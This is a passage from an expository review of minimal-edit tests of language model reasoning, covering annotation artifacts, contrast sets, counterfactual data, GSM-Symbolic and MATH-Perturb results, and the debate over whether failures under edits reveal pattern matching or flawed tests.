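# Validity problems in minimal-edit tests of language model reasoning

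## How minimal-edit tests work and what they assume

A minimal-edit test probes how a language model arrives at its answers. A tester takes a question the model can answer, changes a few words or numbers, and checks whether the model's new answer is correct for the edited question. Accuracy on ordinary test questions cannot show whether a model worked a problem out or reproduced the reply that usually follows similar text. Minimal-edit tests are meant to distinguish the two, because a model that used a method should be able to apply it to the edited question, while a memorized reply would be wrong.

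Here is a problem of the sort that fills grade-school workbooks:

*Maya's bakery makes 12 rolls in the morning and 15 in the afternoon. She packs the rolls into bags of 3. How many bags does she fill?*

In the original problem, 12 rolls and 15 rolls packed in bags of 3 make 9 bags. Renaming Maya to Tomasz leaves the answer at 9, as anyone who followed the original would see at once. Replacing 12, 15 and 3 with 14, 26 and 4 changes the answer to 10, but the method is still to add and then divide. A third edit keeps the original numbers and adds a *distractor clause*, which has no bearing on the answer, such as "the bakery opens six days a week." A reasoner should ignore the six and answer 9 again.

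All of these are *answer-preserving edits*, which leave the correct answer, or at least the method for finding it, unchanged. Testers can produce them in bulk from a *template*, a question with blanks for the names and numbers. The GSM-Symbolic benchmark of 2024 generates its math problems this way. An *answer-changing edit* alters the correct answer in a known way. For example, if Maya gives away half of the morning's rolls before packing, 21 rolls remain and she fills 7 bags. For both kinds of edit, the tester marks the model's answer against an *answer key*, the answer that the test's creators count as correct.

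The two kinds of edit catch opposite faults. A model that ignored most of the question could pass any number of name swaps, and only an answer-changing edit would expose it. Answer-changing edits might miss the opposite fault, since a model that reacted to every irrelevant detail could do well on them and still fail when only a name changed. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) makes the same distinction between invariance tests, which use edits that should make no difference, and sensitivity tests, which use the smallest change that should flip the answer.

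### Answers without the question

Much of the interest in such edits goes back to 2018, when two groups showed that simple classifiers could do well on *natural language inference*, a popular test of reasoning, without seeing half of each question. In this test, a model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and must decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open (labelled "neutral"). Crowd workers had written the hypotheses in the largest datasets. For the Stanford corpus, SNLI, a worker read a photo caption and wrote one sentence that was definitely true of it, one that might be true and one that was definitely false.

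In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained fastText, an off-the-shelf classifier that treats a text as a bag of words and word pairs, on hypotheses without their premises. A hypothesis by itself has no correct label, since "A man is asleep" may follow from one caption and contradict another. The classifier should therefore have done no better than always choosing the most common label, but on SNLI it scored 67.0%, against 34.3% for that strategy. On MultiNLI, a later dataset with more varied sources, it scored 53.9% on test items that resembled its training data and 52.3% on items that did not, against about 35% for the most common label.

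The clues came from the workers' writing habits. When they had to write a false sentence about a photograph, they often used "nobody" or said the people in it were asleep, so both became signs of contradiction. For true sentences, they often replaced specific words with general ones, such as "guitar" with "instrument". Sentences that might be true tended to be longer because workers added an adjective or a motive. The instructions may have encouraged some of these habits. Their worked example described two dogs running through a field, then gave a true sentence about animals outdoors, a possibly true one about puppies running to catch a stick, and a false one about pets sitting on a couch. Gururangan and colleagues used the term *annotation artifacts* for such patterns, which result from how people wrote the dataset and make it possible to find answers without the intended reasoning.

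Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) also ran this check, using a neural classifier on ten datasets, in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*. Their *hypothesis-only baseline* did better than always guessing the most common label on six of the ten, with an accuracy of 69.0% on SNLI and about 55% on MultiNLI.

A high hypothesis-only score can reflect knowledge of the world or flaws in how the dataset was made. One of the six datasets asks about participants in an event, for instance whether they were sentient. The classifier scored 86.6% on it, above the best published result of the time, partly by using the fact that experts are sentient and campaigns are not. Another dataset, FN+, has hypotheses made by automatically replacing single words, which sometimes produced ungrammatical sentences such as "That is the way the system creations". In a sample of the classifier's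 decisions, Poliak and colleagues found that 88% of the sentences it correctly labelled as entailed were grammatical, compared with only 20% of those it correctly labelled as not entailed. FN+ was in effect an early minimal-edit test, and the classifier could use the errors its edits introduced to predict the label.

Gururangan and colleagues also tested whether full models, which do receive the premise, rely on artifacts. They split the SNLI test set into items that fastText had classified correctly from the hypothesis alone and items it had misclassified. DIIN, a strong model at the time, scored 93.4% on the first group and 72.7% on the second, and they concluded that such models rely heavily on artifacts. The gap is suggestive, but items whose hypotheses give away the label may also be easier for a model that uses both sentences.

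Editing the items is a better check. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) did this in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. They picked examples whose label a model could guess from one sentence, or from the words without their order. They kept the sentence that gave the label away and rewrote the context around it so that the correct label changed. A model that relied on the artifact should then get the edited item wrong. RoBERTa, a pretrained language model from 2019, scored between 75% and 90% on seven of the eight kinds of label change, but only 42% where a neutral pair had become an entailment. A bag-of-words model scored 16% on one half of the 600 edited items and 24.3% on the other. An artifact therefore shows that a model could ignore the context, but not that it does. A broader follow-up, *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs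 with Counterfactuals* (2023), found that some models given the full input do rely on such cues, depending on the task and the data.

The classifiers in these studies are outdated, so their scores don't show how well current models reason. But similar artifacts still appear in newer data. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave SNLI's original instructions to GPT-4 and two other language models. The resulting data were easier to game than the human-written original. A hypothesis-only classifier scored between 86% and 96% on them, compared with 72% on SNLI. GPT-4 repeated the phrase "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times.

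Multiple-choice tests have the same weakness. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave twelve models the answer options without the question. All twelve beat chance, and GPT-5 got 55.7% on a set of grade-school science questions. Some of this success came from shallow cues. In one item about exothermic reactions, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the car engine because every other option belonged in a kitchen, a shortcut that failed when a gas stove replaced the engine. But the models' written reasoning often included a guess at the missing question. On science items, the guess matched the real question 83% of the time when the model answered correctly and 9% of the time when it didn't. Reconstructing a question from its options and then answering it requires much of the skill being tested.

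### Contrast sets and the consistency score

If a test set has gaps that let simple rules succeed, more questions from the same writers will have the same gaps. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) proposed editing the existing questions instead. An expert, ideally one of the dataset's authors, alters a test question slightly so that the correct answer (usually) changes. The edited question keeps any artifact the original contained, so when the answer changes, a rule based on that artifact gives the wrong answer. The editors work without consulting a model, so that the edits do not target one model's quirks. Adversarial examples, by contrast, are made by looking for changes that alter a model's output but not the correct answer.

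The underlying picture is geometric. Imagine every possible input as a point with its correct label attached. The *local decision boundary* around a question *x* is the set of all labelled points within some small distance ε of it:

{(*x*′, *y*′) : *d*(*x*, *x*′) < ε}

"Boundary" is a loose term, since the set is a neighbourhood in which the correct label varies. A *contrast set* is any sample from that neighbourhood, typically of questions whose answers differ from the answer to *x*. Nobody has a satisfactory formula for the distance *d* between two English sentences, so the editors judge it themselves.

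The scoring is strict. A model earns credit for a contrast set only if it answers every member correctly, including the original question, and its *consistency score* is the percentage of sets that it passes. Gardner and colleagues built contrast sets for ten datasets and tested models at or near the best of 2020. Scores fell on all ten. Five of them:

| Dataset | Task | Original questions | Edited questions | Consistency |
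|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | Reasoning over numbers in a passage | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| NLVR2 | Is a sentence true of two photos? | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| BoolQ | Yes/no questions about a passage | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| IMDb | Is a film review positive? | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| UD English | Which word does a phrase belong to? | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |

The consistency scores in the last column can look worse than they are. On IMDb, each set holds two reviews, the original and one edit. If a model's errors on the two were independent, it would classify both correctly in 79% of sets (0.938 × 0.842). The reported figure is 77.8%, so the IMDb consistency score adds almost no information beyond the two accuracies.

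The result was different on the grammar task, UD English, which also has two sentences per set. Random errors would have given the parser a score of about 30%, but it got 17.3%, not far above 10.7%, the lowest score possible given its two accuracies. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the last phrase belongs to "talks", but if the ending is changed to "with great urgency", it belongs to "demanded". The parser mostly attached the phrase to the same word both times. This is a real finding about that parser that neither accuracy figure would have revealed.

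To check whether the edited questions were harder than the originals, Gardner and colleagues answered both versions themselves on four of the ten datasets, with at least 100 pairs each and nobody answering their own edits. Their score fell by 0.4 points on IMDb. On Quoref, which tests tracking who is who in a passage, it fell by 6.8 points, compared with 15.1 for the model. Roughly half of the model's drop on Quoref could therefore come from questions that had become harder or less clear for everyone. The other six datasets had no such comparison. Gardner and colleagues also point out that a contrast set can only provide evidence against a model, because a failure shows a mismatch somewhere near *x* but a pass covers only the few edits that someone thought to write.

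### When edits remove artifacts

Edited questions can also be used for training. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to revise film reviews and SNLI sentence pairs so that a different label applied. The workers had to keep the text coherent and make no unnecessary changes. For example, they changed a scene from the "worst ever" to the "wildest ever" and a rating from 3 stars to 8. A training set that combines originals with such revisions is called *counterfactually augmented data*.

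Classifiers trained only on the original reviews did poorly on the revised ones. A linear classifier's accuracy fell from 80.0% to 51.0%, about chance, and that of a small neural network (a Bi-LSTM) fell from 79.3% to 55.7%. BERT, which had first been trained on a large amount of other text, fell only from 87.4% to 82.2%. After training on both versions, the Bi-LSTM reached 92.0% on the revised reviews and did slightly better than before on the originals. It improved because some words that had predicted the label no longer did so in the combined data. "Horror" had marked negative reviews and "romantic" positive ones, but editors left both words in place, so each now appeared equally often under either label. Training on both versions also weakened such cues in the SNLI pairs. A hypothesis-only classifier scored 60.2% on the original test items after training on originals, and 44.0% after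 training on a mixed set of the same size.

In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) worked out the conditions under which edits clean a dataset in this way. They start from a strict assumption. They argue that in a true test of language understanding, no single word should carry any information about the label, because competent readers know about negation and sarcasm and would not judge a review by the word "amazing". They call a task with this property a *competency problem*. If the task has two labels, the probability of either one given any word *w* must be exactly one half.

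Now let people collect the data. Suppose that whenever *w* turns up with the label that feels wrong for it, they discard the example with probability *r* and draw another. The share of examples with *w* that have the favoured label then rises from 1/2 to

1 / (2 − *r*)

Suppose reviews that contain "amazing" are evenly split between positive and negative. If people discard half of the negative ones, two thirds of the "amazing" reviews left in the dataset are positive. Collecting more data from the same people does not reduce this skew, but makes it easier to detect.

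The proof shows that edited data is free of skew only if one of three conditions holds: the data had no skew to begin with; every edit adds the word where it was missing and deletes it where it was present, which isn't feasible for real sentences; or the correct label flips in half of the edits. The last condition works because a label flipped at random half the time is independent of the original label, so a word that survives from the original no longer correlates with the label. If every edit flips the label, a word that editors never change keeps its correlation in reverse, and "horror" becomes associated with good reviews. Kaushik and colleagues avoided this by training on originals and revisions together, where the two skews cancel.

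Real edits roughly bear the theory out. In the contrast sets for BoolQ, editing a typical word flipped the label about 43% of the time, and most of the skews disappeared. In those for IMDb, every edit flipped the label, and the edited reviews were as skewed as the originals. The proof, which is intended as a guideline, assumes that edits to different words are independent of one another, and no human editor can manage that. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) showed that editors who work fast tend to alter only one or two of the features that determine a label, which limits what a model can learn from the edited data.

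Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objected to this severe starting point. If reviewers like pizza, then both "pizza" and "amazing" in the sentence "the pizza was amazing" correlate with praise, and the competency definition treats the two correlations as equally spurious. But replacing "the pizza" with "the movie" preserves the sentiment, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. Eisenstein used a toy grammar to show that a word can correlate with the label even if changing the word never changes the label, and that changing a word can change the label even if the two are uncorrelated. Someone who knows the task therefore has to decide which edits should preserve the answer, because no one can tell this from word counts in a dataset.

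### Naturalness, key validity and isolation

That decision has to be right for every edited question. An edit *e* turns an original question *x*, whose key is *y*, into an edited question *e*(*x*), to which the testers assign the key *y*′. For a name swap or a distractor clause, *y*′ is the same as *y*. Suppose a model answers *x* with *y* but answers *e*(*x*) with something other than *y*′, and the testers conclude that it lacks the reasoning it seemed to show on *x*. That conclusion depends on three assumptions about *e*(*x*), and each can fail while the other two hold.

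*Naturalness* means that *e*(*x*) reads like something a person would write in earnest. If the edit inserts the sentence "A hexagon has six sides" between Maya's rolls and her bags, the answer is clearly still 9. But nobody writes workbook problems like that, and a model that goes wrong may be reacting to the odd text. Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MICE)*, required their automatic editor to produce fluent text, so that a changed prediction could not be attributed to text unlike anything in normal use. Careful human editing can leave traces too. BERT could tell Kaushik's revised film reviews from the originals 77.3% of the time, where guessing gives 50%, although on the much shorter SNLI sentences it did little or no better than always naming the larger class.

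*Key validity* means that careful readers of *e*(*x*) would agree with *y*′. Suppose testers add the sentence "Six of the afternoon rolls are burnt" as a distractor and keep 9 as the key. Many sensible people would assume that a baker does not sell burnt rolls, subtract the six, and answer 7. A model that does the same is marked wrong even though it read the problem sensibly.

If 5% of edited questions have an answer key that careful readers would reject, a flawless reader loses up to five points, and under a consistency score with four edits per set it could fail almost a fifth of the sets. Checking the keys takes labour. Srikanth and Rudinger had a second person label their edited items without seeing the intended answers, and agreement was substantial (a kappa of 0.78 and 0.76 on the two halves, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). Kaushik and colleagues showed each revised SNLI pair to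 three new workers and discarded about 9% of the data. Without such a check, even well-meant changes can introduce errors. Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *BenchMarker*, found that MMLU-Pro, a harder remake of a popular multiple-choice test, had gained questions with more than one correct answer when new machine-written options were added.

*Isolation* means that *e* changes only the feature it is supposed to test. Making an edit minimal does not guarantee this, because there is seldom one obvious minimal edit. When two workers revised the same film review under the same instructions, the places they changed overlapped by only about a quarter, so each must have changed something the other left alone.

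When an edit to a math problem adds an unintended difficulty, the new numbers are usually the cause. For example, the edited problem might have the bakery make 4,187 rolls in the morning and 6,358 in the afternoon, and pack them in bags of 15. The text is natural enough for a large bakery, the correct answer is clearly 703, and the method is still to add and then divide. But the edit was meant to test whether the model can apply that method to new numbers, and it now also tests long division. Psychologists use the term *auxiliary task demand* for something a test requires besides the ability it is supposed to measure. A tester could separate the two by also giving the model the bare calculation, (4,187 + 6,358) ÷ 15. If the model gets that wrong as well, its failure on the bakery problem is no evidence that it cannot handle word problems.

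## The view that failures under small edits reveal pattern matching

Suppose a model solves a bakery problem but fails an edited version that reads naturally, has a correct answer key and needs no harder arithmetic. Many researchers conclude that the model never had a method for such problems. They reason that the method for Maya's rolls doesn't depend on Maya's name, the number 12 or the days the bakery opens, so anyone who has it can use it with other names and numbers and ignore the opening days. A model that can't do this must have reached its first answer some other way, most likely by reproducing the steps that followed similar problems in its training data.

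Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known test of this view in *GSM-Symbolic*. They define logical reasoning as taking logical steps towards a goal that is new to the reasoner, since a reasoner could solve a familiar problem by remembering the solution. By *pattern matching* they mean finding the closest material seen in training and following its steps. A model might recognize a type of problem as well as a particular sentence, so it could solve many problems that it had never seen word for word.

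In a later reply to critics of their statistics, they put the argument in terms of probability. Let *o* be an original question and *x* the same question with new names. For what they call a "true reasoner":

P(*x* correct | *o* correct) = 1 and P(*x* correct | *o* wrong) = 0

Changing the name in the problem from Maya to Tomasz doesn't affect whether a person can solve it. But Gemma2-9B, a small open model from Google, missed some renamed versions of questions that it had answered correctly in their original form. The team used *greedy decoding*, in which a model always outputs the most likely next word, so the same text should produce the same answer each time. The new names must therefore have caused the errors.

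The standard is so strict that a solver with a 3% chance of a slip on each question would fail it, though few people would say that such a solver lacked the method. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that people slip too, but they think people very rarely do so on grade-school arithmetic when they have scratch paper.

### New names, new numbers and more clauses

GSM8K is a popular collection of grade-school word problems that need only the four basic operations. Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 of its 1,319 test questions into templates with blanks. For each blank, they set a range of values and any conditions the values had to meet, such as making a division come out whole. They generated 50 variants of each template and arranged the resulting 5,000 questions into 50 test sets, each with one variant of every template. The team read ten variants per template and rechecked any question that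 fewer than two models had answered correctly.

Mirzadeh and colleagues tested 25 models, ranging from open models with two billion parameters to OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview. Every model saw eight worked examples before writing out its steps. Since all 50 variant sets call for the same reasoning, a model with the right methods should score about the same on each. The gap between the best and worst scores was more than 12 points for Gemma2-9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original 100 questions was above the middle of the range for the variants. The researchers suggest that some of the original questions had leaked into the training data.

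The average drops varied by model, and some models had none. Gemma2-9B fell from 87.0% on the originals to 79.1% on the variants and Phi-3.5-mini from 88.0% to 82.1%, but GPT-4o went from 95.0% to 94.9%. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, have since re-examined the statistics behind these drops.

Changing only the names had little effect on scores, while changing the numbers lowered them and made them vary more. This is evidence against the simplest version of the view, that a model recites a stored text, because a new name alters a stored text as much as a new number does. The result is consistent with a model that has learned the form of a problem together with its usual values. Harder arithmetic could also explain the lower scores, so the team extracted the equations from Gemma2-9B's written solutions and checked them. The model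 got 98.9% of its equations right on GSM8K and 98.3% on the variants.

Other versions of the templates removed a clause or added one or two. In one problem, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so an hour costs $31. Without the second rate, it costs $36. With a third rate of $0.30 after 25 minutes, it costs $24, and also adding a 25% discount on bills over $10 lowers that to $18.

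| Model (accuracy, %) | Original 100 | One clause fewer | New names and numbers | One clause more | Two clauses more | Distractor clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 85.9 | 80.7 | 63.4 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9B | 87.0 | 84.4 | 79.1 | 68.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.4 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.9 | 94.5 | 94.3 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 93.6 | 92.7 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

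Added clauses require more work, so any solver that sometimes makes mistakes should do worse on problems that include them. Mirzadeh and colleagues therefore stress how fast the scores fell. Gemma2-9B lost 11 points with the first additional clause and another 26 with the second. If each clause added one step with the same risk of error, the second loss would have been slightly smaller than the first. However, the team acknowledge that a clause can add more than one step, and the phone discount also requires the solver to check a condition. The strongest model they tested, o1-preview, showed no decline as clauses were added, so the small models' weakness was not shared by every language model of 2024.

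### The distractor set

The largest drops came from GSM-NoOp, a set of problems with distractor clauses. "No-op" is a programmer's term for an instruction that does nothing. In its best-known problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average." The answer is 190. Both o1-mini and Llama3-8B, a small model from Meta, subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

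In another problem, Liam wants to buy some school supplies. The problem includes their current prices and the fact that prices were 10% lower last year because of inflation. He should pay $291 now, but o1-preview took off 10% and answered $261.90. In a third, a customer buys ten loaves of sourdough at $9 each and ten muffins at $3 each and plans to donate some of each. The loaves cost $60 more than the muffins regardless of the donation, but both o1 models left out the donated items and answered $39.

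GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% on the ordinary variants to 63.1% with a distractor, and o1-preview's fell from 92.7% to 77.4%. Phi-3-mini's accuracy with a distractor was more than 65 points below its GSM8K score. Mirzadeh and colleagues attribute the failures to models turning statements into operations without understanding them. For example, the models often multiplied when a problem mentioned a discount, whatever the context. The researchers suspect that similar statements in the training data usually did require a calculation.

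A model that recognized the kiwi problem and repeated its usual steps would ignore the remark about small kiwis and get the answer right, so the distractor results can't show that a model had memorized how to solve the original problem. At most they show that it reacts to certain kinds of phrase in a fixed way, and a sensible reader might also think the remark was there for a reason. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) found almost no drop in accuracy for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 after an audit removed the debatable distractors.

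Mirzadeh and colleagues also gave the models solved examples, and the failures that remained are harder to explain away. In one experiment, they put eight solved variants of the same question, without the distractor, before the edited one. The models they highlight did not improve beyond normal variation. In a second experiment, the eight examples came from other distractor problems, and each solution ignored its distractor. Anyone unsure whether to count the small kiwis could have learned the tester's convention from those examples. Llama3-8B did no better with them, and Phi-3 did slightly worse. But these are small models from 2024. Some other models that were weaker on ordinary problems improved a good deal when given solved variants of the same question, a result the team calls notable but does not explain.

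Training on harder problems did not help much either. After the team trained Phi-3.5-mini on 10,000 problems with one additional clause, the model improved slightly on new problems of that kind but got worse on problems with two additional clauses. The team concluded that the models' reasoning is fragile and "may be more akin to sophisticated pattern matching" than to true logic.

### Edits that break the old method

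If a model has memorized a method, the most revealing edit is one that makes the method wrong. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) includes two edited versions of each of 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a collection from American high-school competitions. The *simple* edit keeps the original method valid and usually just changes the numbers. The *hard* edit changes about as little of the text, but the original method no longer works. Both edits change the final answer, so a model can't succeed by repeating the old one.

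Twelve PhD students with strong mathematical backgrounds wrote the edits and double-checked their own work. A second annotator then verified each answer independently. Huang and colleagues also checked every problem on which o1-mini's answer differed from the answer key and confirmed that the key was right. To measure how close the edited texts were to the originals, they used each edited text as a search query among all 279 originals. Its own original almost always came up first, even for the hard edits.

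| Model (accuracy, %) | Original | Simple edit | Hard edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| o1-preview | 87.8 | 87.8 | 72.4 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6 | 31.5 | 10.0 |

All 18 models did worse on the hard edits, but that alone proves little because these edits require more advanced mathematics and would lower a good student's score too. The wrong answers are better evidence. One original problem seats ten people at a round table, chooses three at random to give a presentation, and asks for the probability that they sit in consecutive seats. The answer is 1/12. In the hard version, the three present in a set order, and the first must sit next to the second and the second next to the third. The second presenter must therefore sit in the middle, which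 happens in a third of the cases where the three sit consecutively, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed in ten of 20 attempts. In three of those failures, it reduced the new condition to "three consecutive seats" and answered 1/12.

In another original problem, the task is to find all integers *n* that satisfy an equation. The hard version changes the equation and requires only the smallest solution. In five of 20 attempts, o1-mini solved the new equation correctly but listed both solutions, 10 and 13, as the original problem required. It answered correctly in the other 15, so a memorized routine evidently does not rule out a correct reading of the question.

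Huang and colleagues estimated how common this was by inspecting 20 errors on problems where the model had solved an easier version. They attributed 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to memorization. With so few cases, the true share for o1-mini could be from about a fifth to three fifths. Literal recitation was much rarer. For 15 of the 18 models, less than a tenth of the errors on the hard version repeated the answer to the original problem, and the wording of the two solutions almost never matched. Most of what the team call memorization is applying a technique without checking that it still fits.

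These results are stronger evidence than a drop under answer-preserving edits because they predict *which* wrong answer will appear. When a name changes, any wrong answer counts as a failure, whether it came from a memorized method, a careless slip or an odd reading of the question. When an edit breaks the method, a model that still uses it should give the old method's answer. How much such an answer tells a tester depends on the ratio

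P(old answer | memorized method) / P(old answer | some other error)

Most problems have many possible wrong answers, so a random error will rarely match the original answer, and the ratio is high. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) uses the simplest form of this logic by changing one number in a problem and checking whether the model still gives the original answer. That answer is also hard to defend as a fair reading of the edited problem, whereas 185 kiwis can be defended that way. But a hurried student who missed the words "in a specific order" would also answer 1/12, so the wrong answer alone doesn't show whether the model applied a memorized method or skimmed the problem.

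Knowing whether a model saw the original problems in training helps to distinguish memorization from other explanations. Of the 279 problems, 164 come from MATH's training set and 115 from its test set. MetaMath-13B, a model specialized in mathematics, solved 32.3% of the original training problems but only 5.2% of the original test problems. When simple edits changed the numbers, it solved 7.3% and 7.8%. Its score fell only on the training problems, which is what memorization would produce. The difference was small for stronger models. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking lost about five points on edited training problems and gained more than three on edited test problems.

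Huang and colleagues also showed the models the original problem with its solution. This improved nearly every model's performance on the simple edits. On the hard edits, it fixed 24% to 40% of the large closed models' errors but also turned many correct answers into wrong ones, and for most models the net gain was less than five points.

Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, applied the same design to newer models. They took 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one riddle, a cowboy arrives in town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the edited version he leaves on Monday, which is simply three days after Friday. Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged 84.9% on the riddles and 50.7% on the edited versions. Of the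 errors on the edited versions, 90.8% came from looking for a trick. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest drop, and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of the two largest.

They then measured memorization directly by giving each model the first 40% of a riddle and asking it to continue word for word. The better a model had memorized a riddle, the more likely it was to solve it (an odds ratio of 1.43, where 1 means no relationship) and the less likely it was to solve the edited version (0.76). Difficulty can't easily account for both results, because the edited versions need no trick and the 100 human participants scored 80.5% on them, compared with 50.5% on the original riddles. However, the models had their extended reasoning switched off and gave only a one-sentence explanation, so the scores reflect quick answers and not the models' best performance.

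Medical cases give similar results. In psychology, the *Einstellung effect* is people's tendency to stick with a familiar solution that no longer fits. *MedEinst* (2026) tests for it with edited cases whose details count against a familiar diagnosis. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly gave the familiar diagnosis 60.9% of the time, significantly more often than some less capable models, and larger models were no more resistant than smaller ones.

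### Newer models and answer-preserving edits

Newer and larger models have mostly done better than those of 2024 on answer-preserving edits, though the edits still cause some errors. In *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness*, Sun, Dai and colleagues (2025) inserted unrelated sentences into GSM8K problems. A sentence without numbers barely affected OpenAI's o3, which scored 97.4% before and 97.0% after. With a sentence that contained numbers, such as "He runs 60 meters each sprint" in a problem about renovating a house, o3 scored 95.7%. The corresponding scores for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open model, were 94.1%, 94.0% and 84.5%. The larger drops from sentences with numbers support the idea that models tend to calculate with whatever numbers they find, but o3's score fell by less than two points.

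Sun and colleagues also deleted the final sentence of each problem, which contains the question. GPT-4o still gave the expected answer 36.6% of the time and o3 35.2%. Sun and colleagues took this as a sign of memorization, and some of the solutions matched those for the full problems. But when a problem says that someone buys a house for $80,000, spends $50,000 on repairs and raises its value by 150%, most readers would guess that the missing question asks about profit. Part of the score may come from sensible guesses, as with the multiple-choice tests that withheld the question.

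Rewording has a larger effect on small models. *MathRobust-LV* (2025) tested 34 models on high-school problems that were reworded but kept the same numbers and answers. Smaller models lost between 9% and 11% in accuracy, and stronger ones lost less. Edits may cause more failures on harder problems, since *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) gives examples of frontier models losing accuracy on altered olympiad-level problems.

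The broadest recent test is *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), which altered standard benchmark questions with typos, stray spaces, quotation marks, added context and paraphrases. Human and machine checks found that 99.8% of the sampled questions still contained everything needed to answer them. For each type of edit, *Brittlebench* reports the drop in a model's score under the most damaging example. On six multiple-choice benchmarks, typos and other word-level edits lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by an average of 6.5 points and GPT-5's by 9.3. The largest average drop for any type of edit was about 21 points, for Llama 3.1 8B when characters such as quotation marks surrounded the prompt. Picking the most damaging of several edits makes the drops larger than a typical edit would produce, and part of the difference may be noise.

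*Brittlebench* also measures how often edits change whether a model gets a question right. Let *Y* be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The variance of *Y* then has two parts:

Var(*Y*) = variance between questions + average variance within a question

The variance between questions is large when a model always gets some questions right and others wrong. The variance within questions is large when the result on a single question depends on its form. If a model is right on every version of one question, wrong on every version of a second and right on half the versions of a third, the total variance is 0.25, and a third of it lies within questions. That share would be zero for the "true reasoner" of Mirzadeh and colleagues. Romanou and colleagues found it to be about half for most open models and more than a quarter for the two commercial ones. They ran each version only once, so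 the share includes any randomness in how a model generates its answers.

These results show that the models are unstable, but they provide little evidence about whether the models use memorized methods. If a model solved questions by matching them to remembered text, a paraphrase should lower its accuracy at least as much as a typo would. Paraphrases lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by only 0.4 points and the open models' by at most about 1.2, though GPT-5's fell by 5.7. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and its smoother wording may have made some questions easier. In the main tests, the models also had to answer with just a letter, and GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning. Letting Claude Opus 4.5 write out its reasoning raised its overall accuracy but only reduced its average drop under word-level edits from 2.8 points to 2.4.

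Song, Han and Goodman (2026), in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, draw a more cautious conclusion from such evidence than Mirzadeh and colleagues did. Their survey covers edits that reorder answer options or premises, rename characters or variables in code, and slightly alter stories about false beliefs. They classify the resulting drops in performance as failures of *robustness*, meaning that a model performs adequately but not consistently, and they leave open whether models reason as people do. They report two proposed causes, a lack of robustness and overfitting to public datasets. A lack of robustness only restates the drop, so overfitting is the only explanation of the two, and it is the one the pattern-matching view depends on.

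### Predictions that set the view apart

A fall in accuracy on edited questions does not favour the pattern-matching view over its rivals, because unclear or faulty edits would also lower scores, as would a tendency to slip that models share with people. The view differs from both in what it predicts about training. A faulty question should lower accuracy whether or not a model has seen the original. If models rely on memorized methods, simple edits should mainly hurt on problems that were in the training data, as they did for MetaMath-13B. Edits that break the method should hurt most where the model remembers the original best, as happened with the riddles. The wrong answers should also be the ones that the old method gives, and there is no particular reason to expect those from an ambiguous question.

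The idea that people make the same mistakes is harder to distinguish from the pattern-matching view, because people also follow familiar solutions. To differ from it, the pattern-matching view has to predict that models and people who know the original problem equally well will respond differently to the edit. Someone who knows the cowboy riddle by heart but can also count days should notice that the cowboy leaves on Monday in the edited version, while a model that has memorized the riddle should still give the answer about the horse. Fascendini and colleagues excluded the eight trials in which a participant already knew the riddle, so their human scores come from people who had no memorized answer to override.

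## The view that many failures belong to the test

Many researchers think that language models can fail edited questions because of flaws in the test, just as a student who can do long division may fail an exam because the questions are badly worded or the time is too short. They argue that a drop in accuracy has several possible causes, so the drop alone can't show that reasoning is missing. Someone can accept this argument without believing that models reason well. Much of it comes from psychology, where researchers who study infants and animals have long had to infer what their subjects know from their behavior.

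### Competence and performance

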